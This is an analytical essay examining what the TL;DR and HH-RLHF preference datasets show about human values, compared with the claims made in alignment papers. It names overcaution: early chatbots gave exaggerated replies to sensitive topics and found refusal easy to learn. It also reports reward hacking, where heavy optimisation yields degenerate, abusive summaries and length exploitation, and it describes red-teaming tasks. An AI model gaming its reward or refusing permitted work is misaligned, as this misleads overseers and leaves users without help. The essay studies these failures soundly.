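# What preference datasets can and cannot show about human values: the claims of alignment papers compared with their data

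## How does a choice between two texts become a claim about human values?

A preference dataset is a collection of choices between texts. Annotators (also called labellers, crowdworkers or raters) are paid to read two language model outputs for the same prompt and mark the one they think is better. AI developers use these choices to train chatbots and other language models, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The two public datasets that matter most here are the TL;DR dataset, OpenAI's 2020 comparisons of short summaries of Reddit posts, and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 comparisons of chatbot replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. Such datasets contain choices that particular people made on particular tasks under particular instructions, but researchers who work with them often write that their models capture "human preferences" or "human values".

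### From one comparison to a trained model

A Reddit user planning her wedding wrote a long, anxious post. Her mother had left when she was 14, she feared trying on dresses would make her cry in front of her future mother-in-law, and she could not get her bridal party together. A language model wrote two summaries of the post. In Summary A, she doubts whether to try on wedding dresses and whether her bridal party can get things done. In Summary B, she fears she will "turn into a blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law.

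Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) printed this pair as an example of a hard comparison in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the paper behind the TL;DR dataset. Four annotators chose A and three chose B. The researchers considered A inaccurate, because the poster never explicitly doubts whether to try on dresses, and B accurate but missing the gist of the post. The annotators' instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, from capturing the essence of the post down to matching its style, and gave more weight to those near the top. They also said there were no hard and fast rules for trading one quality against another.

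Seven votes on one pair are unusual. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison, so a pair like this would normally enter the dataset as a single line containing the post, the chosen summary and the rejected summary. Which summary was marked as chosen would depend on which labeler was assigned the pair.

In RLHF, researchers next use the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an output and returns one number. (Anthropic's researchers call theirs a preference model.) The OpenAI team started from a language model that could already write summaries, added a final layer that puts out a single score, and trained it to score chosen summaries above rejected ones. Then comes the reinforcement learning. The language model writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. For a post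 x and a summary y, the algorithm maximises

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability the model in training assigns to the summary, and π₀(y|x) is the probability the starting model assigned to it. The second term penalizes the model in training for diverging from the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty. This keeps the model's summaries similar to the text on which the reward model was trained.

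*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It raises the probability of the chosen text relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the baseline. DPO uses the same kind of data and the same statistical assumption as training with a separate reward model, so it adds nothing to what the choices can show about people.

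### What the score means

That assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns paired comparisons into scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If two summaries have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. A gap of 2 points gives 88%.

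To fit the scores, researchers minimise a loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted the recorded choices. For one comparison it is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and the training algorithm averages it over the dataset. When the chosen summary leads by 1 point the loss is 0.31; when it trails by 1 point the loss is 1.31. Training therefore pushes hardest on the comparisons that the model has the wrong way round. Taken alone, a single comparison would push the gap up without limit, since a larger lead always lowers the loss. What holds the gap down is that the same network has to fit thousands of other comparisons too, and some of them pull the other way.

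The percentages can be good forecasts of annotators' choices. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind HH-RLHF, checked how often annotators had picked the higher-scoring of two replies at each size of score gap. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness data, the results matched the formula very closely. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident. These forecasts are for choices by the same pool of annotators on the same kinds of conversation.

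A single score means nothing by itself. Adding 100 points to every summary of the wedding post leaves the gap between A and B unchanged, because (r(A) + 100) − (r(B) + 100) = r(A) − r(B). Every prediction stays the same, so no comparison could reveal the extra points. Rafailov and colleagues and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, both point out that the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt. If a summary of the wedding post scores 3 and a summary of another post scores 1, the wedding summary is therefore not necessarily better. The OpenAI team set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the Reddit users' own summaries averaged 0. Rafailov and colleagues also show that such shifts leave the best language model under the RLHF objective unchanged, so they don't harm training. But because the scores can be shifted this way, they can't be read as amounts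 of quality, let alone amounts of value.

### One gap, several populations

Suppose now that many annotators compare A and B, and 70% of the labels go to A. If the model is free to set any gap g between the two, the average loss is

−0.7 log σ(g) − 0.3 log σ(−g)

which is smallest when σ(g) = 0.7. That gives g = log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. (The four-to-three vote on the wedding post would give 0.29.) The only fact about the annotators in this calculation is the 70%. Perhaps 70% of them firmly prefer A and would choose it every time, while the other 30% are just as firm about B. The gap is 0.85. Or perhaps every single annotator is torn, and would pick A seven times out of ten. The gap is again 0.85.

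Researchers have interpreted the randomness in the formula in two ways. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes the formula as a common way to allow for people being noisy or inconsistent. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) treats as canonical the reading that the randomness comes from drawing an annotator from a population whose members each have their own bias. The fitted score is the same under either interpretation.

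There is a further possibility, which is that some annotators have no preference and the interface makes them choose anyway. If 40% firmly prefer A and the remaining 60% guess, A collects 40% plus half of 60%, which is 70% of the labels, although nobody prefers B at all. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that anonymous forced choices cannot separate such cases, however many of them researchers collect. They also worked out which extra questions would. One is to put the same comparison to the same annotator twice, and another is to let annotators abstain. Their formulas give these figures for the 70/30 case:

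| Who is behind the labels | Labels for A | Fitted gap | Two annotators disagree | One annotator, asked twice, switches | Would abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% always choose A, 30% always choose B | 70% | 0.85 | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone is torn 70 to 30 | 70% | 0.85 | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| 40% always choose A, 60% have no preference and guess | 70% | 0.85 | 42% | 30% | 60% |

The figures for repeated questions hold only if annotators judge afresh the second time. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it would appear to have a firmer preference than they do. Saravanan and colleagues tested their formulas only on simulated data, so which of these populations produced a real dataset is still an open empirical question. The answer matters because averaging the labels loses little if everyone is torn, but overrules the same 30% of people every time if annotators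 are firmly split.

The gap between two texts' fitted reward scores also doesn't show who the annotators in the minority are, or how much they stand to lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but that the reward model isn't given, such as the annotator's identity. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are asked whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users are well off and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, while poorer students lose advice they need to pay for college. If 80% of users vote against the grant information, the fitted gap is about 1.4 against it, whether the other 20% care a little or a great deal.

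Fitting one score to people who disagree is in effect holding a vote. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that applies the mathematics of voting to alignment, finds that Bradley–Terry training, given unlimited comparisons and complete freedom in setting scores, ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an annotator prefers the output to a randomly drawn alternative. This rule favours outputs that most people find acceptable over outputs that some love and others hate. It may be a sensible way to settle disagreements, but the annotators did not choose it, and a different rule could pick a different winner from the same preferences.

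### Four levels of claim

Statements about preference data differ in how far they reach. In the wedding example, four levels look like this:

1. Recorded choices: four of seven annotators chose summary A.
2. These annotators' preferences under these instructions: OpenAI's annotators, following OpenAI's guidance, slightly preferred A.
3. A wider population's preferences: people in general prefer summaries like A.
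4. Human values: summaries like A better reflect what people value.

Each level needs evidence that the one below it does not supply. Moving up without that evidence is slippage.

To infer annotators' preferences from their recorded choices, researchers need reason to think the choices were not guesses, slips or shortcuts. Repeating questions, letting annotators abstain and knowing how they worked would all help. In an earlier OpenAI study, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that their summarisation models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. They suspected that some annotators were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Choices made that way partly reflect the shortcut. A claim about preferences should also state what instructions the annotators received. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as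 one that is good "according to our judgments", and they trained annotators to agree with those judgments. Lambert's lecture on RLHF, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, lists as an open question whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values.

A claim about a wider population needs either a sample drawn from that population or a new test with different annotators. Bai and colleagues say their reward model's forecasts should hold for the people who use the chatbot "if they are well-represented by our crowdworker distribution". Halpern and colleagues add that a reward model must also generalise to new outputs and new prompts. Both of these requirements apply even to a claim about the original annotators, because they judged only a small part of what a language model can write.

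No survey of preferences, however large, can by itself justify a claim about values. Even if researchers knew which summaries everyone prefers, they would still have to argue that preferring a summary expresses a value, and then show that the comparisons measure that value rather than, say, a taste for longer text. Researchers who study measurement call this construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is said to measure. Alignment papers rarely make the argument. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most do not define values and use preferences as a stand-in for them. They built their sample outwards from four highly cited papers, so the finding describes the field's central papers better than its peripheral ones. Zhao is one exception, writing that a reward "is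 not the same thing as human values" and treating it as a modelling device.

### Aims and results

A sentence can mention human values without overclaiming, since it may state an aim (what researchers hope to achieve) rather than a result (what they have shown a dataset or a model to do). Ziegler and colleagues open with a broad aim. They write that information about values often comes in natural language, and that learning rewards for language is a key to making reinforcement learning safe in the real world. Their results concern four small tasks, which are continuing a passage in a positive or a vividly descriptive style and summarising two kinds of text. They warn that success with their own annotators "does not show that those human evaluations capture what we really care about". They are right to mention values in the aim and to limit the results to their annotators' judgements.

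Some statements of purpose could be mistaken for findings when read out of context. Stiennon and colleagues write that optimising against their reward model "is supposed to make our policy align with human preferences", where "policy" means the language model in training. They are describing what the optimisation is for, and in the next sentence they concede that the reward model "isn't a perfect representation of our labeler preferences".

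Bai and colleagues also begin with an aim: they "would like to develop techniques" for training helpful, honest and harmless AI. But one heading in their list of contributions states a result: "Alignment with Human Values Has Many Benefits and Essentially No Cost to Performance". The findings under it are mostly about performance. After training on annotators' choices, the larger models did as well as before or better on standard language tests, and models already trained on code got better at programming. These tests are evidence about the benefits and the cost, but they cannot show that the training aligned the models with human values, which the heading presupposes.

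## What does a reward model trained on the TL;DR summaries represent?

The TL;DR dataset grew out of a disagreement between researchers and their annotators. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues sent Reddit posts, each with four machine-written summaries, to annotators working through the data-labelling company Scale AI, who chose the best summary of each post. Under the short instructions, a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and a bad one included information that was not in the post. After the language model was trained on 60,000 of these choices, its summaries beat the ones Reddit users wrote for their own posts in 96% of head-to-head tests, while a crude rule that copied the first three sentences of the post beat the users' summaries in 97%.

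The researchers read the same summaries and, unlike the annotators, preferred the users' own. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the announcement of the study, describes the users' summaries as accurate and better at capturing the overall message. The model copied whole sentences from Reddit posts 71% of the time, and the instructions had not told annotators to penalise copying. The training had worked in the sense that the model learned what its annotators preferred, but the researchers wrote that "those preferences did not always match our own".

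To compare their judgments with the annotators', two of the researchers answered a sample of the same questions. With four summaries to choose from, two people guessing at random would agree 25% of the time. On the Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with each other 61% of the time, annotators agreed with each other 46% of the time, and a researcher and an annotator agreed 38% of the time. (These figures come from the paper's appendix; its main text gives 46% for researchers and annotators.) The figures that involve researchers have margins of error of about 5 points, so the annotators may not have agreed with each other much more than with the researchers. But the researchers' standards were clearly more alike than the annotators' were.

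A team that finds such a mismatch could keep the data and describe the result as a model of those particular annotators' preferences. The OpenAI team wanted the model to reflect their own view of a good summary, so they changed how they chose and trained annotators for the next study.

### Teaching annotators the researchers' standard

Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few early annotators, discussed disagreements with them and drafted instructions for a larger group recruited through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labelling services, Scale and Lionbridge. New annotators did a paid training round on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who met a minimum threshold for speed and for agreement with the researchers' choices.

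Annotators' training continued on the job. Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers compare annotators, show them cases of disagreement and fire the lowest performers. Annotators could ask questions in a chat room and at office hours, and occasionally discussed disagreements with the researchers on video calls. The team paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, which weakens the motive to take shortcuts such as checking for copying, though speed was still one of the conditions for keeping the job.

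Annotators had to write down their interpretation of each summary before they saw the post. They then read the post and marked their choice on a nine-point confidence scale. Stiennon and colleagues published one such record with the public data. The poster had been in a car accident in the Netherlands and wanted an investigation into how fast the other driver was going. A model's summary garbled the story, turning a slide of two to three metres into "2-3m damage to my car". The annotator wrote "Unclear what happened" about the other summary, which was the poster's own, but still chose it with a confidence of 8. The reward model is trained without these confidence ratings, which might have helped distinguish firm preferences from near-guesses.

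OpenAI's *Model Card* (2020) for the smaller of its two summarisation models states that "we explicitly defined what a 'good' summary was ourselves" and that the researchers passed this definition on to the annotators. It adds that the model's behaviour is "influenced ultimately by us". On this account, the annotators' choices reflect the researchers' standard more than the public's preferences.

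### What the annotators compared

Stiennon and colleagues started with about 3 million Reddit posts, each with a summary by the person who posted it. They kept only posts from subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that a general reader could follow. They removed posts about certain subjects, such as graphic sex and suicide, and posts too long for the model's input. They then kept only posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, which left 123,169 posts.

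About two thirds of the posts in the TL;DR dataset concern relationships, and r/relationships alone supplies 54% of the training posts. Many raise moral questions. In one, a woman asks what to do about a boyfriend who neglects both her and his physics doctorate for a video game. The annotators judged how faithfully a summary would convey her post to someone who could not read it, not whether she or her boyfriend was in the right. The dataset can therefore contain very little about how annotators think people should treat each other, even though many of its posts are about that.

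The researchers collected 64,832 comparisons for training. About 44% of the comparisons used to train the final reward models paired the Reddit user's own summary with a machine-written one. In the rest, both summaries came from OpenAI's models or from simple variations on them. The researchers had no systematic plan for which models to draw on and "chose what seemed best at the time", so the mix of summaries reflects the history of one project. Other researchers still train on this data, as in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026).

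The 48-token limit also shaped what a good summary could be. It leaves room for a sentence or two, so most summaries have to leave something out, and an annotator who wants better coverage will tend to favour the longer summary. With a 500-token limit, the same annotator might favour the shorter one.

### Who the annotators were

*Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's announcement of the study, reports that the team hired about 80 contractors. Of the 21 who answered a voluntary survey, 45% were American, 30% were Filipino, 62% were women, and none was 60 or older. More than half gave an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification.

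That is about a quarter of the workforce, and the respondents were self-selected. The survey also counts each respondent once, although some annotators produced far more of the labels that the reward model learns from than others. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024), which used the annotator IDs in the public data, the 40 busiest annotators supplied 38,065 of the training comparisons, and 10 of them supplied 23,299 of those, or 61%. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can tell from it whether the people who did most of the labelling were American, Filipino or neither.

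### How often the judges agreed

Stiennon and colleagues report that annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Both figures come from one subset of the data, in which the two summaries came from the same small "supervised" model, which had learned only to imitate Reddit users' own summaries. The researchers used this subset because they had labelled more of it themselves than of any other. They left out comparisons on which either judge was indifferent. Their appendix gives rates for other judges and other subsets, and the reward model here is the larger of their two:

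| Judges | Summaries compared | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator and researcher | Both from the small supervised model | 77% |
| Researcher and researcher | Both from the small supervised model | 73% |
| Annotator and annotator | Both from the small supervised model | 69% |
| Reward model and researcher | Both from the small supervised model | 78% |
| Reward model and annotator | Both from the small supervised model | 71% |
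| Annotator and researcher | Training data as a whole (estimate) | 73% |
| Annotator and annotator | Training data as a whole | 72% |
| Annotator and annotator | Both from the larger RLHF model | 60% |
| Reward model and annotator | Both from the larger RLHF model | 62% |

Annotators agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other, so an annotator could stand in for a researcher about as well as a second researcher could. In 2019 the annotators had fallen well short of that. The gap between 77% and 73% is within the margins of error, so it doesn't show that annotators applied the researchers' standard better than the researchers did.

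The 73% also says something about the standard itself. Suppose that in every comparison there is one summary the researchers tend to favour, and that each researcher picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both pick it or both miss it:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 73% gives p ≈ 0.84, so each researcher would disagree with the team's usual verdict about one time in six. Real comparisons mix easy cases with near coin-flips, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that "our judgments" were far from unanimous. Agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons the researchers had discussed with each other. The discussions may have caught oversights or created a consensus that had not existed before.

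The reward model matched the researchers more often (78%) than it matched individual annotators (71%), even though it had learned from the annotators' choices. Training on thousands of choices averages out individual slips, as a vote does. When the researchers pooled the votes of at least three annotators, the majority matched a researcher 84% of the time. The researchers labelled only part of the subset, and that part may have been easier. Even so, one would expect this pattern if what the annotators shared was largely the standard they had been taught.

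Annotators comparing pairs of summaries from the larger RLHF model agreed with each other only 60% of the time (±6 points), where chance is 50%. These summaries were probably close in quality, and a single choice between two of them is weak evidence that the annotator had a stable preference.

### What the reward model picked up

Agreement rates measure how often a reward model correctly predicts annotators' preferences, but not which features of a summary affect its scores. To identify these features, the researchers altered summaries and checked how the scores changed. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. Its scores therefore depended on who did what to whom, and not just on how many words the summary shared with the post.

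Other tests also found shortcuts. One used posts from r/tifu, where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the users' own summaries. The smaller reward model scored the original summary higher only 34% of the time, so it usually preferred the one with the added question, probably because so many posts in the training data do ask for advice. The larger reward model scored the original higher 75% of the time. But it did worse than the smaller one on a different test, scoring a post's title above the same title repeated twice only 58% of the time.

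Length was a more general problem. OpenAI asked annotators to improve summaries with small edits, then had other annotators compare the versions. When an edit made the summary longer, these annotators and the larger reward model both favoured the improved version 89% of the time. When an edit made it shorter, the annotators favoured the improved version 76% of the time and the reward model only 66% (63% in the paper's main text). The reward model had exaggerated the annotators' own preference for length. OpenAI reported that annotators tended to prefer longer summaries and that the trained models adapted by writing up to the maximum length allowed. Annotators preferred the larger RLHF model's summaries to Reddit users' own 70% of the time, or 65% after adjusting for length. Most of the improvement remains after this adjustment, but part of what the reward model rewards is a by-product of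 the token limit.

The researchers also tested their models on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, with no further training. Annotators rated the larger RLHF model's summaries 5.25 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.41 for a model of the same size trained only to imitate Reddit summaries and 5.54 for the news sites' own summaries. The RLHF summaries were much shorter than the news sites' own, and after adjusting for length, OpenAI found that annotators rated the RLHF summaries higher. It took this as a sign that the models "have learned something more general about how to summarize text".

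That is fair for the language models, though the news sites' summaries were a low bar, since even the first three sentences of the article scored 6.23. The evidence about the reward model is weaker. On pairs of news summaries it matched annotators 66.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as annotators matched each other (66.9%). But the appendix to Stiennon and colleagues also reports that a rule of always picking the longer summary matched annotators 62.4% of the time, so the reward model's advantage over the length rule was only about 4 points. On Reddit summaries from the small supervised model, the same rule managed only 54%, against 71% for the reward model, which had clearly learned much more than length about Reddit posts. In all these tests the judges were still OpenAI's annotators, working from OpenAI's instructions, so the results cannot show that anyone else would make the same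 choices.

In a final experiment, the researchers tested how far the scores could be trusted as a target. They trained a series of language models against an earlier version of the reward model, each with a weaker penalty than the last for straying from the starting model. Annotators then compared the results with Reddit users' own summaries. The summaries improved with light optimisation but got worse with more, even as their predicted scores kept rising. Eventually, the higher a summary's predicted score, the less likely annotators were to choose it. For a post asking whether 28 was too old to take up gymnastics, a heavily optimised model produced a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended in abuse.

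No annotator wanted summaries like that. The comparisons contained nothing similar, so the reward model's score for such a text was an extrapolation, and the language model had been trained to produce whatever texts scored highest. The reward model predicts annotators' choices only for summaries reasonably similar to those they compared.

### The wording and the evidence

Stiennon and colleagues describe what they built in several ways, some broader than others. When they explain their method, they say the reward model predicts the odds that a summary is the better one, "as judged by our labelers". This is a claim about these annotators' preferences under these instructions, which is the second of the four levels, and the agreement rates support it.

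The abstract of "Learning to summarize from human feedback" describes "training a model to optimize for human preferences". This is accurate if "human preferences" means the preferences of the people who labelled the data. The study has no evidence about the preferences of people in general, and a larger dataset of the same kind would not supply it. The researchers selected annotators partly for agreeing with the researchers' own judgments and then corrected those who disagreed, so the annotators' choices are weak evidence of what untrained readers like.

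The introduction contrasts the usual way of training language models with "what we care about—generating high-quality outputs as determined by humans". The researchers did care about quality and had defined it, but "as determined by humans" leaves out that the humans had learned the definition from them. Similarly, one of their checks that "these human preferences reflect a real quality difference" is the agreement between annotators and researchers. This agreement shows that annotators had absorbed the researchers' idea of quality, so it is evidence of real quality only for someone who already accepts that idea. The researchers also tested whether their models were merely exploiting length or copying. Those tests are better evidence, because they rule out particular ways in which the judgements could have been shallow.

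"Learning to summarize from human feedback" uses its broadest language when discussing the work's wider effects. It gives as its motivation the benefits of aligning algorithms with "the designer's preferences", which is exactly what its procedure does. Three sentences later, it suggests that optimising "human preferences" could make applications such as YouTube's recommendations "more aligned with human well-being". The paper words this as a hope about future applications, with a "may", so it does not misreport a result, but the study did not measure anyone's well-being. In the paper's own example, YouTube's recommendations promote clickbait because people click on it. Clicks, like preference labels, record people's choices, and they can be bad evidence of what is good for those people.

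The same discussion contains a caveat that many later papers could also have included. The researchers write that it is probably wrong to treat researchers' labels as the "gold standard" on tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave. They add that people from the groups the technology affects should help to define good behaviour and should be hired as annotators. OpenAI repeated the point in its announcement and added that the procedure is "not a method for determining what the desired model behavior should be", so someone has to choose the standard before a model can be trained towards it.

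"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" calls deciding what makes a good summary "fairly straightforward". The OpenAI model card is more careful, saying that the decision "may seem straightforward" but rests on priorities and assumptions. The evidence favours the model card. The researchers disagreed with each other on about a quarter of comparisons, and Ziegler and colleagues had already seen a group of annotators settle on a different idea of a good summary from their own.

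The TL;DR data therefore support a second-level claim. The reward model predicts which of two short summaries of a Reddit post annotators will choose after learning OpenAI's criteria, and it does so about as well as one annotator predicts another. To support a third-level claim, researchers would have to show the summaries to people they had not trained, and the Reddit users who wrote the posts would be an obvious group to start with. Annotators usually preferred the larger RLHF model's summaries to the ones these users had written, but OpenAI did not ask the users whether they agreed.

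## What does a reward model trained on HH-RLHF represent?

For the TL;DR dataset, OpenAI's researchers decided what a good summary was and taught annotators to apply their standard. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to know whether RLHF could make a chatbot more helpful and less harmful, and they mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Whether this makes HH-RLHF a better record of people's own values than the TL;DR dataset depends on who the annotators were and what exactly they chose. In the harmlessness part of the dataset, annotators picked the more harmful response, which the dataset labels "rejected".

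### Two tasks with opposite goals

For both parts of the dataset, annotators chatted with a language model that gave two replies at each turn. The annotator marked which reply fitted the task better and how strong the preference was, and then the conversation continued. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. The researchers left out comparisons on which the annotator had marked the weakest preference and gave the rest equal weight, however strong the preference.

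In the helpfulness task, annotators asked for help with anything the model could do in text, such as answering a question or editing a document, and chose the more helpful and honest reply. The researchers gave them detailed instructions to judge whether the assistant helped as a friend or an expert would, along with sample replies and comments. In one sample, the user asks what flights from Dallas to Atlanta cost. If the assistant quotes $317, it must have made the figure up, and the researchers called this "a terrible response". They preferred that the assistant admit it has no live prices but give a rough estimate, rather than only say it can't search the internet. They also told annotators that the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. Annotators had a fair amount of guidance on what counts as helpful, though less than OpenAI's annotators had on summaries.

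The researchers titled the harmlessness task "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things" and asked annotators to get obnoxious, offensive and harmful statements out of the model. AI developers call this kind of attack red teaming. At each turn, annotators chose the more harmful reply. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe the task in more detail in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* and explain that they left "harmful" undefined because the concept is complex and subjective.

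Annotators could interpret "harmful" very differently. Partway through the project, the researchers suggested that their regular annotators treat factual errors about important matters as harmful. They also suggested testing the model with nonsense questions, such as why it is important to include machine screws when cooking pasta. One annotator might pick the more racist of two replies as more harmful, while another might pick the less accurate one, and the dataset would record both choices as judgements of harm.

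The replies came from three kinds of language model, nearly all with 52 billion parameters:

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| First model, with no training on annotators' choices (the "base" data) | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| First model, showing only the replies that an early reward model scored highest | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated roughly every week | 22,000 | 0 |

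The first model was trained to behave as if it had just read sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. It wrote the replies in about 95% of the harmlessness comparisons, with no reward model to filter them, so the harmlessness data mostly stayed at that model's level while the replies in the helpfulness data improved with later models.

### Who made the choices

The researchers recruited annotators in the United States through Upwork and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). When they began choosing a group of "select" annotators, about 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers judged these people mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They did not check which replies the annotators had picked, because they expected people who write well and hold interesting conversations to be good judges of replies too. The select group,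 including recruits from Upwork, came to about 30 people, who regularly received high-priority tasks. A larger group of MTurk workers mostly did red teaming, on a less regular schedule.

Two other figures of about 80% in Anthropic's papers are easy to confuse with this one. MTurk workers supplied about 80% of the data and Upwork workers the rest, but this split doesn't measure how many people did the work. Ganguli and colleagues report that about 50 of some 300 red-teamers carried out about 80% of the attacks. Their count includes many attacks that the researchers did not use to train the reward model.

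Anthropic sent both groups an anonymous survey, and 115 general workers and 28 select workers responded. The 115 general workers were about a third of the 324 people who did red teaming. Of these respondents, 94 were white, one was Hispanic and none was under 25. About two thirds had at least a college degree, roughly twice the share in the US population. Among the 28 select workers, 19 were white and none was over 54. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers could not test whether people of different backgrounds chose differently.

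Anthropic's annotators and researchers picked the same reply in about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, where chance would give 50%. In the OpenAI study, annotators and researchers agreed on 77% of one subset of summaries, but those annotators had gone through training and selection that Anthropic's had not. Bai and colleagues call the 63% figure poor. They suspected that the 320 comparisons were unusually hard, since the reward model's accuracy was several points lower on them than on the full test set. But the researchers had already removed comparisons in which the annotator felt almost indifferent.

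Some of the disagreement may have been legitimate, because a reply can help one person and be useless to another. An annotator in the helpfulness task had written the request and knew what they wanted, while a researcher was reading somebody else's conversation. The instructions asked annotators to consider whether a reply was an attempt to "directly help me".

Other choices are hard to defend in this way. The researchers told annotators to reward only replies that were both honest and helpful, yet annotators often preferred replies with web links that did not work. It is much more likely that they didn't click on the links than that they valued fake ones, as inferring values directly from their choices would imply. Bai and colleagues had not expected them to do much fact-checking.

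Annotators also sometimes disagreed with each other about harm. Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to rate how successfully each of 1,000 attacks had made the model say something bad. They measured agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker using Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. The reviewers rated whole conversations rather than choosing between replies, but their disagreement suggests that the annotators did not share one idea of harm that a reward model could learn.

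### Why the "chosen" reply is not the one annotators chose

Each comparison in the public dataset has a "chosen" reply and a "rejected" one. In the helpfulness data, the "chosen" reply is the one the annotator picked. In the harmlessness data, the annotator picked the more harmful reply, so the "chosen" reply is the other one. Ganguli and colleagues confirm that Anthropic trained the reward model to predict which replies red-teamers had found *less* harmful.

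*Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024) counted words from a list of harmful terms in HH-RLHF and found 616 in "chosen" replies and 779 in "rejected" ones. For a list of offensive terms, the counts were 139 and 221. As expected, the "rejected" replies contained more of both kinds, but the "chosen" replies still contained many of these terms.

Later descriptions can omit this detail. For example, *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes HH-RLHF's annotators as judging "which response is more helpful or harmless".

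The inversion preserves the order within a single pair of replies, because if reply A is more harmful than reply B, then B is less harmful than A. But no annotator picked B as a good reply or was looking for one. When both replies are insults, the milder insult becomes the "chosen" reply. As with the summaries, only the gap between the two replies counts in training, and the gap between a bad reply and a worse one can be as large as the gap between a bad reply and a good one.

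Each conversation also continued from the reply the annotator chose as more harmful, so conversations tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues designed the task this way so that annotators could fully trick and exploit the models, which suited their other research on harmful behaviour. They came to think this design had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to have annotators pick the better reply.

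The main limitation that "Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" reports is that its data showed models what not to do but gave little guidance on what to do instead. Refusing is easy to learn and is probably enough for a high score on most harmful requests. The researchers wanted a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation". Beyond the first turn of a conversation, however, their models never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request might look like. Earlier in the project, many of their chatbots gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

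In early versions of the task, annotators provoked the model and then picked the less harmful reply. Some found it confusing to try to elicit harmful replies and then reward the less harmful one, and they made mistakes. Having them pick the more harmful reply instead may therefore have made individual labels more reliable but less informative about good behaviour.

### What the passed-over replies contain

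An outside team later read thousands of the replies. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited HH-RLHF by examining its contents, training models on it and surveying 100 papers that cite it. They first read 400 conversations from the harmlessness part to work out a set of categories. They then took a random sample of 4,200, a tenth of the harmlessness conversations they were studying, and sorted the "chosen" replies:

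| Category | What the model does | Share of "chosen" replies |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Writes nonsense, doesn't understand, repeats the question or asks for more information | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Gives an explicit answer to the harmful request, or expresses harmful opinions about minority groups | 43.7% |

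By this count, only about one in eight of the replies a reward model learns to favour in these conversations is a good example of harmless behaviour.

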